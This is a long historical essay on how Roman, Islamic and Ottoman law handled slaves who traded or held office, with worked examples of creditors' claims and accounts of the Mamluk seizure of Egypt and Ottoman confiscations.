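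The jurist Servius held that the peculium was worth nothing unless something remained after deducting the slave's debts to his owner. The owner had already given up the old oxen, so he had benefited only by the extra cost of the new ones, and that was all he owed. If the old pair had fetched 800 and the new pair had cost 1,000, the seller could get 200. The two claims for full payment probably did not help the seller, because the owner had given his order to the slave and not to him, and Aubert thinks that a slave who rented a farm did not count as its manager. Servius thus left the rest of the loss with the seller, who had supplied good oxen on credit and could not get them back.

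### One failed business under different claims

A numerical example makes the differences clearer. Suppose a slave has a peculium of 10,000 sesterces, all of it trading stock. He owes his owner 3,000, merchant A 6,000 and merchant B 5,000, all for the business. The debts total 14,000, so at least one of the three will not be paid in full.

If the owner knew nothing of the trade, A and B can claim only on the peculium. The owner deducts his 3,000, which leaves 7,000. If A sues first, he gets his 6,000 and B gets 1,000. If B sues first, he gets 5,000 and A gets 2,000.

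If the owner knew about the trade and let it go on, the merchants can insist on proportional shares instead. Each creditor receives

share = claim × (stock ÷ total claims) = claim × (10,000 ÷ 14,000)

which is about 71 per cent of what the slave owes him.

If the owner had instead appointed the slave to manage the shop, the owner would owe A and B the full 11,000. He would still have the stock, but he would have to raise another 1,000 and would not recover the 3,000.

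| Claim | Left to the owner | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *De peculio*, A first | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| *De peculio*, B first | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| *Tributoria* | 2,143 | 4,286 | 3,571 |
| *Institoria* | −1,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |

Julian gave a similar example of a slave whose stock was worth 30 gold pieces and who owed 15 to his owner and 15 to each of two other creditors. The owner paid himself the full 15 and left the other two to split the rest. Julian said the owner should have taken only 10, an equal share.

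Creditors had to choose between the claim on the stock and the claim on the peculium. In the example, A would prefer to claim on the peculium if he could get to court first, but B would then wish he had claimed a share of the stock. Gaius thought the claim on the peculium was usually better, because a slave might trade with only a quarter of what he had. If this slave also had land worth 5,000, his peculium would be 15,000. After the owner took his 3,000, the remaining 12,000 would pay both merchants in full, while the claim on the stock would still reach only 10,000. A creditor who could prove an order or an appointment could recover everything from the owner, and Gaius said nobody in that position would be foolish enough to go looking for a peculium.

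If the business failed, the owner lost least when he had known nothing about it. Knowing about the trade cost him about 857 sesterces in the example, and appointing the slave as manager cost him 4,000. An owner who wanted to limit his losses therefore had a reason to hand over a fund and stay out of the business, which also meant giving up much of his say in how the slave ran it. An owner who wasn't watching could still lose the whole fund. But this incentive meant that some of a slave's freedom to trade came from the rules on who paid his debts, and did not depend on the owner being generous or liking him.

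Zwalve even calls slaves with a peculium the Roman equivalent of modern companies. Other historians dispute the comparison. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020) argue in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* that businesses run by jointly owned slaves had limited liability but only "a small measure of entity shielding". Entity shielding protects a business's assets from its owners' personal creditors. Some legal scholars, including Heine and Quintavalla (2023) in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, now look to the Roman claims for ideas about AI.

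### What Callistus asked the emperor

In 222 a man named Callistus wrote to the emperor Severus Alexander about a contract with a slave. Only the reply survives, a single sentence dated 29 April. Zwalve infers from it that Callistus had done business with the slave and wanted to sue the owner, that the owner said he owed no more than the peculium, and that Callistus asked whether he could recover the rest.

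The emperor's lawyers told Callistus that owners were normally liable on their slaves' contracts only up to the peculium. But they had no doubt that he could sue for the full amount if the slave had been acting as a manager in the business for which the owner had appointed him, or up to the value of the benefit if the owner had benefited from the deal. An order from the owner to Callistus would also have made the owner liable for the full amount, though the lawyers didn't mention this. Nobody knows whether Callistus went to court or what happened if he did.

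His chances depended on facts that were difficult for him to prove. To show a benefit, he needed to know where the money had gone inside another man's household. The seller of the oxen had the same problem, because he could not calculate his claim without learning what the old pair had sold for. Even the size of a peculium was hard to establish because, as Aubert explains, it took an independent audit of both the owner's and the slave's accounts.

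Proving that the slave was a manager could be just as difficult, because a shop he ran for his owner might look the same to a customer as one he ran out of his peculium. If the stock was in the owner's account and the owner had put the slave in charge, Callistus could recover everything. If it was in the slave's account, he might get only what remained after the owner had paid himself. A careful merchant would have asked which it was before giving credit, but he would most likely have had to ask the slave.

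## How much wealth Roman slaves controlled, and why their firms stayed small

The jurists explained what a slave could do with an owner's money, but most of the sums in their cases are round figures chosen for the sake of argument. Business documents are better evidence of how much money slaves handled. Some of the best concern Hesicus (also spelled Hesychus), the slave who lent money to the grain dealer Eunus at Puteoli.

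The tablets come from the papers of the Sulpicii, a group of freedmen who lent money there. Archaeologists found them in a villa outside Pompeii in 1959. *The Latinity of C. Novius Eunus* (Adams 1990) prints the two most important ones. Adams, a linguist, was interested in the spelling because Eunus wrote one copy of each in his own hand, with many mistakes, next to a scribe's clean copy.

On 28 June AD 37, Eunus acknowledged a loan of 10,000 sesterces from Euenus Primianus, a freedman of Tiberius, and promised to repay it on demand. Euenus was absent and made the loan "through Hesychus, his slave". Eunus pledged as security about 7,000 modii (some 45 tonnes) of Alexandrian wheat and 200 sacks of chickpeas, lentils and other food, all stored in a public warehouse. At an illustrative price of 3 sesterces a modius, the wheat alone would have been worth 21,000 sesterces, more than twice the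 loan.

He borrowed the other 3,000 on 2 July. The historian David Jones, cited in Judaism and Rome's *An oath sworn to Jupiter (TPSulp 68)* (2022), thinks Eunus was buying grain cheaply when the ships from Alexandria came in and hoped to sell it for more later in the year. If so, the plan went badly, and on 15 September 39 he still owed 1,250 sesterces. He swore by Jupiter, the deified Augustus and the spirit of the emperor Caligula to pay by 1 November, and agreed to a penalty of 20 sesterces for each day he was late. The penalty would have exceeded the debt after 63 days.

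Eunus calls Hesicus a slave in both documents, although some modern summaries, including the commentary by Judaism and Rome, make him a freedman. In 37 Hesicus belonged to Euenus. By 39 he belonged to Caligula, who had probably inherited him, and had a second name, Euenianus, which showed that Euenus had previously owned him. Under the new wording of the debt, Eunus owed the money to Hesicus himself or to one of the Sulpicii. The change of owner had evidently not stopped Hesicus from collecting.

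The legal historian Feliciano Serrao concluded that Hesicus traded with a peculium and that nobody had appointed him manager. Petrucci (2021), in *Organizzazione ed esercizio delle attività economiche nell'esperienza giuridica romana*, reports that Serrao thought the same of Diognetus, the slave who let Hesicus the warehouse space. Serrao's view of Hesicus fits the tablet of AD 39 better than the one of AD 37, in which Hesicus openly lends on behalf of his absent owner.

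The two loans came to more than ten years' pay for a legionary but were small by the standards of Puteoli. The Sulpicii lent up to 1,280,000 sesterces over twenty years, according to Trismegistos, a database of ancient texts. The Sulpicii were former slaves and could own what they earned.

Privatus, a slave owned by the colony of Pompeii, collected rent for the town. In June AD 59 he signed for two payments from the banker Lucius Caecilius Jucundus for the use of the public pasture, 1,000 sesterces on the 6th and 1,675 on the 18th. The town could own a pasture, but it needed a person to take the money. The handbook *Pompeii* translates the receipt, which the town's two chief magistrates sealed, with Privatus adding his own seal under each of theirs. Since the magistrates were overseeing the transaction, Privatus probably had little say in what happened to the money afterward.

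### The emperor's cashiers

The emperor's slaves dealt with much larger sums. Schermaier puts these "often wealthy" slaves at the top of slave society. In the same volume, Pierangelo Buongiorno writes that the emperors used their own slaves and freedmen to run Rome's water supply, and later almost every branch of the administration. The slaves who held the cash and made payments were called *dispensatores*.

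Musicus Scurranus, the slave with the Gallic treasury post, was one of them. His memorial (number 5197 in volume VI of the standard collection of Latin inscriptions) lists only the sixteen under-slaves who were with him in Rome when he died, so he probably had more in Lyon. Two of the sixteen looked after his silver.

The elder Pliny, who died in AD 79, mentions two other dispensatores in his *Natural History*. Rotundus, a slave who was dispensator of a province in Spain under the emperor Claudius, had a silver dish that weighed 500 Roman pounds and eight more of 250 pounds each, about 800 kilograms of silver in all. The other man was paymaster for a war in Armenia, and Nero freed him for 13 million sesterces, a thousand times what Hesicus lent Eunus and thirteen times the minimum fortune of a senator. Pliny remarked that this was the price of the war and not of the man, presumably because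 he thought the money came out of the army's funds.

Neither man was typical. Pliny mentioned Rotundus while complaining about luxury and the paymaster while listing the highest prices ever paid for human beings, so he was looking for extremes. His figures may also be wrong, because large numerals were easy to miscopy. Most slaves who had a peculium left no memorial or archive, and those who lost everything were the least likely to leave one. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci note that Roman comedy and poetry suggest the funds were small, and many historians think that a typical peculium was worth very little.

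The historian Paul Weaver found in *Familia Caesaris* (1972) that the emperors' dispensatores, the slaves who handled their cash, often remained enslaved into their forties, about ten years longer than slaves in other clerical posts. Roman law gave owners good reasons to delay freeing these men. Whatever a slave received belonged to the owner at once, while a free agent usually had to transfer what he had received. An owner who suspected theft could seize a slave's peculium without a lawsuit and question him under torture, but he would have had to take a freedman to court and prove the loss. A slave who still hoped for freedom also had more to lose by stealing.

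So dispensatores came to control so much money partly because they had no rights. An owner had such complete power over his cashier that it was safer to leave him alone with the cash than a free man. That power did not solve the agency problem, if Pliny was right about the paymaster, but it made the risk acceptable to the emperors.

The emperor's slaves and freedmen had their largest role in government in the second century, under the first Antonine emperors. Equestrians, the rank below senators, later replaced those in the top posts. According to Buongiorno, this was partly because Romans had come to see the emperor's role differently and were less willing to treat governing the empire as the business of one man's household.

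### Whether a slave with a fund was a company

The best-documented slave fortunes were made in government, and historians disagree about how much private owners used slaves to build firms. In 1984 the Italian scholar Andrea Di Porto argued that several Romans could buy a slave together and give him a peculium to run a joint business with limited liability. Serrao, who worked closely with him, wrote of Roman groups of companies, unfair competition and trademarks. Petrucci, who sides with them, admits that this language was a little provocative, and some of their critics were ferocious.

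Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci took up the idea with the economist Enrico Perotti in *Depersonalization of business in ancient Rome* (2011). They argue that the slave-run business was functionally equivalent to the modern corporation, and that it could exist separately from its owners because the slave who ran it was not a legal person. An earlier version, *Early elements of the corporate form* (2009), lists four features it shared with a corporation: it could outlast changes of owner, its manager could bind the owners directly, its owners had limited liability, and it had some entity shielding.

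They also point out that limited liability was a concession to creditors in Rome, whereas in modern law it is a concession to investors. A Roman owner had to pay more than before once the praetors let creditors claim against the peculium, while an investor in a modern company pays less of its debts than a partner would.

Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014) raise the most technical objection in *Incomplete Organizations*. They accept that owners had limited liability but think the ordinary peculium probably had no entity shielding. If they are right, merchants who gave credit to a slave's shop had to share its stock with the owner's personal creditors.

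Suppose a slave's shop has stock worth 10,000 sesterces and owes merchants 10,000. Its owner is bankrupt, with another 10,000 elsewhere and debts of 30,000 to personal creditors. With entity shielding, the merchants take the stock and are repaid in full. If the law did not separate the shop from its owner, all the creditors would share 20,000 in proportion to claims of 40,000, and the merchants would get 5,000, half of what they are owed. But on this view of Roman law, the merchants could claim only on the stock, while the personal creditors could claim on everything. If all claims on the stock counted equally, the merchants would get a quarter of it, or 2,500. Hansmann and colleagues call such a business "a sort of anti-entity", because its creditors were worse off than if the law had not separated it from its owner.

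The evidence for this is indirect. Augustus gave soldiers a special fund, and creditors of that fund had first claim on it, ahead of the creditors of the soldier's father. Hansmann and colleagues infer that creditors of an ordinary peculium had no such priority, since otherwise the soldiers' rule would have been unnecessary. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because a soldier could spend his fund and leave it by will. That made it much closer to being his own property, and the rule may reflect that difference. Di Porto thought that creditors of an ordinary peculium had priority too.

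Hansmann and colleagues concede that slaves' funds often had some shielding in practice. If an owner had three slaves with separate funds, the creditors of one fund could not claim the assets of the other two. Each fund's creditors competed only with people who had lent to the owner himself, and rich Romans tended to borrow for election campaigns. A merchant could usually foresee such a campaign and stop giving credit to the candidate's slaves.

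The legal historian Andreas Fleckner is more concerned with how long such a business could last. According to Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Roman Business Associations* (2014), he considers the peculium of a jointly owned slave even less stable than an ordinary Roman partnership, which ended whenever a partner died or withdrew. The same events could end the slave's business, and so could the slave's death, because the peculium then went back to the owners. Investors would not have wanted to tie up capital for decades in such a business.

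Fleckner also doubts that investors used the peculium to organise large ventures. According to Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on the Peculium* (2013), he finds no surviving source in which they did, and suggests that the peculium may have been mainly a way of making gifts to sons and slaves. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci cite other critics. Jean Andreau thinks that the firms were fairly small and that comparisons with modern companies ignore how different the Roman economy was. Alfons Bürge argues that jointly owned slaves were often workers rather than managers, and that any co-owner could break up the business by suing to divide the common property.

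The critics seem to be right that large slave-run firms were rare, or at least nobody has identified one. But the jurists discussed slaves with two shops, several owners and under-slaves who traded on their own account, and it would be strange if such specific problems had never come up. Slave-run businesses with a company's main legal features probably existed, but most of them were small.

### Why the firms stayed small

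Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci think slave-run firms stayed small because agency problems grew as firms got larger. Each extra owner, under-slave or lender might know something the others did not, or do something they could not see.

With several owners, each had to keep an eye on all the others. If it costs *m* for one owner to watch another, then *n* owners together spend

total monitoring cost = n × (n − 1) × m

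Two owners spend 2m on monitoring, three spend 6m, four spend 12m and ten spend 90m. Suppose each new owner's capital raises profits by 10m. A sixth owner would then raise the monitoring cost from 20m to 30m, which uses up the gain, and a seventh would make everyone worse off. The real figures are unknown, but because the cost rises faster than the number of owners, there must be a limit to how many owners a firm can profitably add.

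Co-owners had good reason to watch each other, because a creditor could sue any one of them for the whole of a business debt. If three equal owners appointed a slave to run a shop that owed 9,000, a merchant could sue the richest owner for the full amount. That owner could then claim 3,000 from each of the others, but if one of them had gone bankrupt, he would lose that 3,000 as well as his own share. The jurists could not remove this risk, but they separated the owners' positions where they could. For example, an owner who did not know that the slave was trading kept the right to be paid before outside creditors, even if a co-owner did know.

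The slave might also ignore his orders. Julian discussed a slave who had permission to buy an under-slave for eight gold pieces and bought a more expensive one. Another jurist's case concerned a slave who borrowed money as if for his owner's needs and spent it on something else. Under-slaves could likewise disobey the slave above them. Few such disputes appear in the legal sources, and Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci suggest that this is because slaves could not sue each other and owners could use force. But an owner could punish only the misconduct he found out about, and force did not help him check the accounts.

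Part of the problem was that Roman accounts made it difficult to tell whether a business was making a profit. Bookkeepers listed debts and credits for each activity by date, with no double-entry system and no independent auditors. Bürge points out that the parties also wanted the accounts to show different things. The owner gained if the fund looked small and the slave seemed to owe him a lot, the slave wanted to exaggerate what the owner owed him, and creditors preferred the fund to look large. Roman owners had nothing comparable to the share prices and takeover bids that give modern shareholders some idea of how managers are doing.

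Lenders worried most about the owner, who had the right to take money out of the fund and a strong reason to do so if he expected trouble. The praetors' remedy for dishonest withdrawals was of little use to creditors who could not prove what had been in the fund. The owner could also sell the slave, in which case creditors had a year to sue the owner as the seller. The slave might also go on borrowing, and each new loan left less for the earlier lenders. When creditors divided a trading stock in proportion to their claims, those who had been paid had to guarantee a refund in case others turned up later.

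Lenders could protect themselves by charging high interest or asking for security, as Hesicus did with Eunus. Either method limits how far a business can grow. A shop's profits can cover only so much interest, and a shop with 10,000 sesterces' worth of stock cannot pledge 50,000.

This explanation fits the jurists' cases well, but agency problems may not have been the main reason firms stayed small. Many Roman businesses may have had no use for more capital. Hansmann and colleagues note that craftsmen made lamps, lead pipes, jewellery and clothing at home or in small workshops, and that one prosperous family could usually pay for such a business alone. Even the large brickworks and glassworks depended more on dividing labour than on expensive equipment.

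Politics probably also kept firms small. Under the Republic, companies that collected taxes and built public works for the state seem to have had limited partners and tradable shares, and to have continued after a member died. So the Romans could design a durable firm when the state needed one. But these companies had largely disappeared by the end of the Empire, and nobody adapted the form for ordinary trade. Hansmann and colleagues suggest that aristocrats looked down on commerce and emperors distrusted strong private organisations. Fleckner likewise blames social and political reservations more than legal doctrine. These reservations seem at least as important as the difficulty of monitoring one's partners, because that difficulty did not stop investors from joining the tax companies.

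### What the owner kept

A slave who had built up a large fund still depended on his owner's decisions. The owner could take back the whole fund at any time. He could sell the slave with or without it, and he could keep him in slavery for life unless they had already agreed a price for his freedom. Creditors could recover only what they were owed, and the slave himself could not sue for any money.

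When a slave died, everything in his peculium went back to his owner. Tiberius had always legally owned Scurranus's silver and the people who looked after it, and Scurranus's death gave him control of them as well.

Nero, too, legally owned whatever the Armenian paymaster had, so he could have taken the 13 million sesterces and kept the man as well. Pliny does not explain why Nero instead accepted the money as payment for the paymaster's freedom. Perhaps the money was hard to find without the paymaster's help, or perhaps Nero wanted his other cashiers to keep believing they could buy their freedom.

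## Trading slaves in Islamic law, and slave soldiers who took the state

In the eighth century, Muslim jurists began writing about slaves who traded, and they faced much the same questions as the Romans. A slave in Islamic law was someone else's property and normally had none of his own, so he did not have to pay the alms tax, as Encyclopaedia Iranica's *BARDA and BARDA-DĀRI vi. Regulations Governing Slavery in Islamic Jurisprudence* notes. But he was also a human being who could speak and reason, and jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four schools of Sunni law, concluded that he was already capable of making contracts and that only his owner's rights kept him from doing so.

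An owner could remove this obstacle by giving permission to trade. The slave then became a *ma'dhun*, or authorised slave, who did business on his own account and owed his debts himself. By contrast, Ulpian had said a Roman slave could not really owe anything. Akyüz and Hacak's Turkish study of these merchant slaves, *İslâm Hukukunda Ticari Bir Figür Olarak Tacir Köle (el-Abdu'l-Me'zûn)* (2025), contrasts this Hanafi view with that of the Shafi'i school, which regarded the slave as close to an ordinary agent of his owner. Most of the practical differences between the schools follow from this disagreement.

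### Giving and withdrawing permission

The best-known Hanafi account of slaves licensed to trade is in the *Hidaya*, a late twelfth-century manual by the Central Asian jurist al-Marghinani. Charles Hamilton translated it in 1791, and Cambridge University Press reprinted his translation in 2014 as *The Hedaya, or Guide*, which includes the book "Of Mazoons, or Licenced Slaves".

An owner could give permission in words or by his behaviour. If he saw his slave buying and selling and said nothing, the *Hidaya* treats the slave as authorised. Akyüz and Hacak add that an owner who demanded a regular payment had given permission, because the slave could raise the money only by trading. By this test, the Babylonian and Athenian slaves who paid their owners a fixed sum would have been authorised. But sending a slave out to buy food or a particular garment did not count, since that was ordinary household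 service.

Under Hanafi law, an owner who gave his slave permission to trade could not limit it to one kind of trade. If he told the slave to deal in cloth and the slave bought grain, the grain purchase was still valid. Hanafi jurists reasoned that permission entirely removed a restriction on the slave, rather than delegating the owner's own power, which he could have limited. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, disagreed, as did Zufar, an early Hanafi. They considered the slave an agent, so permission to sell cloth covered only cloth.

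An authorised slave could hire workers, including free men, and could sue and be sued over his business. He could not lend money or give away more than trifles, but the *Hidaya* let him feed a customer, because a merchant had to keep people's goodwill.

To withdraw permission, the owner had to announce it to the people of the slave's market. If only one or two people were there when he announced it, the slave could go on trading. An announcement at the owner's house was enough if most of the traders were present. The slave also had to know. Al-Marghinani worried that merchants who had not heard the news might give credit and then have to wait until the slave was free to claim anything. Shafi'i jurists required no announcement, which fits their view of permission but seems hard on the merchants.

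### Who bore the loss

Akyüz and Hacak work through one failed venture. An owner gives his slave 20,000 dirhams to trade with. The slave, who would sell for 4,000, buys dates for 40,000 from two suppliers. He pays each supplier 10,000 at once and owes each another 10,000. Thieves take some of the dates on the road and the rest spoil, so the business has debts of 20,000 and no assets.

In Hanafi law the debts attached first to the slave's stock and earnings, and then to the slave himself. The suppliers could ask a judge to sell him unless the owner chose to pay the debts. Here they would get 4,000 from the sale, 2,000 each. The owner could not lose more than

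capital he provided + price of the slave = 20,000 + 4,000 = 24,000

The suppliers were still owed 16,000, but only by the slave, and they could not demand it unless he became free. Jurists recognized that this made the claim uncertain, and one of them, Ibn al-Humam, noted that a slave might never be freed.

Under the Shafi'i rule, the suppliers could claim only on the business assets. There were none, so they received nothing and the owner kept the slave. If the slave was ever freed, the suppliers could pursue him for all 20,000. Shafi'i jurists defended the rule by arguing that anyone who traded with a slave knew and accepted the risk. The owner would have done equally well under the Roman rule that capped an unknowing owner's liability at the peculium.

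Akyüz and Hacak place the other two schools, the Maliki and the Hanbali, close to the Shafi'i position. The Hanbali position was less settled, however. Ibn Qudama, a leading Hanbali of the early thirteenth century, recorded one opinion that the debts attached to the slave and another that the owner owed them in full.

| Rule | Owner loses | Suppliers recover | Suppliers still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
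| Hanafi | 24,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Shafi'i | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Owner liable (one Hanbali opinion) | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

The table leaves out the slave, who had much to lose. Under the Hanafi rule, a theft on the road could lead a judge to sell him to a stranger, and he would still owe the rest of the debt after the sale.

The Hanafi rule also favored creditors more than the Roman one did in how it treated the owner's own claims. A Roman owner usually took what his slave owed him before other creditors were paid, but a Hanafi owner received only what was left after the creditors were paid. The *Hidaya* says that an owner cannot be his slave's creditor at all, so if he sold goods to his indebted slave and delivered them before the slave had paid, he lost the price. In the seventeenth century, the Ottoman chief mufti Ali Efendi of Çatalca held that an owner could not interfere with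 a slave's earnings when debts had used them up.

As an exception, the owner could keep collecting his usual payment from a slave in debt, but he had to give the creditors anything above the usual rate. Al-Marghinani explained that an owner who got nothing would withdraw permission, leaving no earnings for anyone to claim.

Akyüz and Hacak argue that merchants were readier to deal with a slave who could be sold to pay his debts, and that this is partly why Hanafi jurists wrote so much about authorised slaves. The eleventh-century jurist al-Sarakhsi gives them nearly 250 pages in the edition Akyüz and Hacak use. Being able to have the slave sold must have helped, but in their example that security covers only a fifth of the debt. Jurists may also have written at length because a slave who could owe money, sue his debtors and do business with his owner raised many more legal puzzles than a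 mere agent did.

The sums such slaves handled are hard to estimate. Al-Sarakhsi passes on a report that al-Abbas, an uncle of the Prophet Muhammad, had twenty slaves who each traded with 10,000 dirhams. A sheep then cost 5 to 10 dirhams, so each slave could have bought at least a thousand sheep. The figures are suspiciously round, and al-Sarakhsi was writing more than four centuries later. His remark that merchants of his own day customarily traded through slaves is better evidence, but he gives no sums for them.

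### Buying freedom by instalments

An authorised slave could become rich in practice and remain a slave for life. A *mukatab* was a slave whose owner had agreed to free him for a fixed price, usually paid in instalments. Ta-Ha Publishers' *Mukhtaṣar al-Qudūrī* (2010), an English version of an eleventh-century Hanafi manual, states that the mukatab leaves his owner's possession but not his ownership. He could buy, sell and travel, but he needed permission to marry and could not guarantee other people's debts.

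Women could make these contracts too. If the owner had sex with a woman after making the contract, he owed her compensation. He also had to pay for any injury to her or her child, and for any of her property that he destroyed. An ordinary slave woman had no such claims against her owner, so the contract gave a mukatab some protection well before she was free.

A slave buying his freedom in instalments could lose both the contract and his money if he defaulted. Suppose he agrees to pay 1,200 dirhams in twelve monthly instalments of 100. He pays for eight months, saves another 60 dirhams, and then falls ill and misses a payment. If somebody owes him money, the judge can give him two or three days to collect it. Otherwise the judge cancels the contract at the owner's request. The man becomes an ordinary slave again, and the owner keeps the 800 dirhams already paid and takes the 60 he had saved.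 Abu Yusuf, one of the founders of the Hanafi school, thought the judge should wait until two instalments in a row were overdue.

So an owner could profit greatly from a slave who defaulted near the end of the contract. The rules were more generous to a mukatab who died. If he left enough to pay the balance, the judge declared that he had become free in the last moments of his life. His heirs inherited the rest, and the children covered by the contract were free. If he left too little, a child born during the contract could continue the instalments, and the last payment freed both the child and the dead parent.

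Under the contract, the owner of a mukatab could not take the slave's earnings as long as the slave kept paying the instalments, whereas a Roman owner could take back a peculium. No ordinary slave in Rome or Athens had so strong a right to his earnings.

### Bomma and the India trade

Merchants' letters name actual slaves, which legal manuals rarely do. Many survive from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo where the Jewish community put its discarded papers. Some concern Abraham Ben Yiju, a merchant who lived in India for about twenty years in the twelfth century, and his Indian slave Bomma, who travelled and traded for him.

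According to Penn Libraries, which spells Bomma's name Bama, Ben Yiju imported goods from Yemen and the eastern Mediterranean, exported Indian products and ran a large bronze workshop. He had a long-standing partner in Aden, Madmun ibn Hasan. Princeton Geniza Lab publishes one account between them, which closed with a balance of 535 dinars in Ben Yiju's favour, 220 of it from a shipment of iron. S. D. Goitein, the historian who did most to publish the Geniza letters, estimated that a modest family could live on about two dinars a month. At that rate, the balance would have supported a family for about 22 years. We don't know how much of this trade Bomma handled.

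But he clearly did more than carry goods. In the 1130s Madmun wrote to Ben Yiju and had several copies of the letter made. The Princeton Geniza Project catalogues fragments of these as *T-S 6J4.14 + T-S 18J2.7*. In another copy, *JRL Gaster heb. ms 1863/13 + T-S 12.416*, Madmun discusses the market for iron in Aden, then greets Ben Yiju and wishes "for your son and Bama the best". A leading merchant showed considerable courtesy by mentioning a slave alongside the owner's son. When Ben Yiju returned to Egypt around 1152, Bomma went with him as his chief trade agent, though it is unclear whether he was still a slave.

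Nothing suggests that Bomma held formal permission to trade. Ben Yiju was Jewish and lived on the Indian coast, so the Hanafi rules may never have applied to him or Bomma. Madmun knew both men, and their reputation probably mattered more to him than the exact limits of Bomma's authority.

Reputation helped a slave agent less when he quarrelled with a merchant far from home. Goitein (1974) translates a deposition about a slave agent named Safi, from the Red Sea port of Aydhab, in *Letters of Medieval Jewish Traders*. A Jewish merchant complained about Safi to the chief of police, a Muslim official. Safi had to face the authorities himself, though he was there on his owner's business.

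### The soldiers who took Egypt

Bomma and Safi had only the power that came from their owners' money and reputation, whereas slave soldiers had weapons. Muslim rulers had bought such soldiers since the ninth century, mostly as Turkish boys from the steppe, hoping that a man with no family or land in the country would be loyal only to his master. Such a soldier was called a *mamluk*, which means "owned". The system depended on dealers taking children from their families year after year.

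Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249, bought many mamluks and kept a regiment of them on an island in the Nile. They lived in barracks, where they learned Islam, riding, archery and the lance. Their master normally freed them after this training and gave them a horse and arms. The most successful became amirs, or commanders. An amir received an *iqta*, the right to collect the revenue of certain villages, and used the revenue to support himself and his own troops, who were often mamluks he had bought. He did not own the villages, and the sultan could give the revenue to somebody else.

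In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died during the war. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been a slave, concealed his death while the army held together. The mamluks played a leading part in defeating the French at Mansura in February 1250. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began giving the best posts to his own followers. On 2 May 1250 a group of his father's mamluks killed him. The army made Shajar al-Durr sultan, and within three months the title had passed to Aybak, a mamluk commander whom she married.

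They could do this partly because they were the best soldiers in the country and had just won a war. Men who had trained under the same master also regarded one another as comrades for life, so when Turanshah threatened some of them, he alarmed the rest. A Roman owner who suspected his cashier could call on other people to seize him, but Turanshah would have had to send soldiers against men who made up much of the army he depended on.

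Monitoring could not have solved this agency problem. By all accounts, Turanshah already knew that the mamluks resented him, but he could not dismiss them safely.

Most of the leading mamluks were legally free before they took power, and a story about al-Salih's reign shows why that mattered. The fourteenth-century biographer al-Subki tells how a jurist in Cairo, Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam, found that several amirs had never been properly freed. The jurist said they still belonged to the public treasury, so their purchases, sales and marriages were invalid. He refused to back down, and eventually auctioned them at high prices so that they could be freed. Al-Subki admired the jurist and may have embellished the story. But it makes sense only if his readers expected a commander to be a free man, and if an amir who had never been properly freed could keep leading troops even though his private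 dealings were invalid.

Former slaves and their descendants ruled Egypt until the Ottoman sultan Selim I conquered it in 1517. One of them, Qalawun, was nicknamed al-Alfi, "the thousander", because his first master had paid 1,000 dinars for him. The Egyptian sultans kept buying boys for their own regiments, and they had good reason to fear these soldiers. Jaja of Opobo, in the nineteenth-century Niger Delta, was another former slave who became a ruler.

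### The sultan's servants and their estates

The Ottomans, too, ran their state through men whom the sultan had bought, captured or taken as boys from Christian families. These men were the sultan's *kul*, which means both "slave" and "servant", and historians disagree about how far they were legally slaves. They could own property and marry free women. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, who died in 1579, was grand vizier under three sultans and married a sultan's daughter. Yaqeen Institute's *Slavery and Emancipation in the Sharia* describes him as a slave and one of the wealthiest men in the realm.

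The sultan could execute such a man without an ordinary trial and take his property. From the fifteenth century the treasury regularly confiscated the estates of officials who had died or fallen from favour, a practice called *müsadere*. According to *The Practice of Confistication About Ruling Class in Ottoman State*, the sultans wanted to stop rivals from emerging and to discourage officials from abusing their office to enrich themselves. A penal code of 1838 forbade confiscation from officials without a judge's decision, and the reform edict of 1839 abolished the practice for everyone.

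Arifî Ahmed Pasha, an eighteenth-century vizier, lost his estate in this way after the government turned against him. *An Ottoman Statesman from Vizier to Treason in the 18th Century* puts his fortune at nearly 60,000 guruş, much of it in cash and real estate, along with weapons and books. Unlike Hesicus at Puteoli, he had title to his property, which an ordinary buyer or debtor would have had to respect, but it did not protect him from the sultan.

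The sultan also confiscated property from people who had never been his slaves. *Confiscation by the Ruler* (Arslantaş 2017) describes the case of Hacı Hasan, a tax farmer from Bursa who died in 1794. Tax farmers were private contractors who paid the state for the right to collect a tax. An official listed Hasan's property at 723,846.5 kuruş (the same coin as the guruş), intending to confiscate all of it. After negotiations, the heirs paid 300,000 kuruş in three yearly instalments and kept the remaining 59 per cent. The whole estate was worth about £90,000 at the exchange rate of 1800.

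Arslantaş (2026) concludes in his thesis, *Confiscation as Governance in the Ottoman Empire, 1750-1839*, that the sultans kept up müsadere mainly because it helped them to control their agents, and only partly for the money. Hasan's case fits this well, since a ruler who cared only about revenue would have been slower to settle for less than half. The thesis also finds that confiscation was slow and expensive, and that the government chose its targets. What it got from them depended on where they lived, what form their wealth took and how well they could bargain. This picture is less sweeping than the one Arslantaş says historians have often given, of müsadere as a mark of despotism and an obstacle to capitalism.

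Viziers and governors had money, and some had troops, but none of them took the state as the mamluks had. Arslantaş stresses that the targets of confiscation had little reason to act together. When one pasha fell, his colleagues could hope to get his post. Turanshah had made the mistake of threatening a whole regiment at once, whereas the Ottoman sultans usually ruined one man at a time. Ali Pasha of Yanina, who governed much of the western Balkans, did rebel, but the sultan's men killed him, sent his head to Istanbul and took his wealth.

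The janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, are a closer parallel to the mamluks. They were armed, lived in the capital and acted together. They overthrew several sultans, but each time another member of the Ottoman family took the throne. The mamluks had broken with their dynasty after killing a single heir. Both groups were armed and united, so those traits alone do not explain the difference. The Ottoman family had by then ruled for centuries, and a janissary commander who claimed the throne would have struggled to get anyone outside his barracks to obey him.

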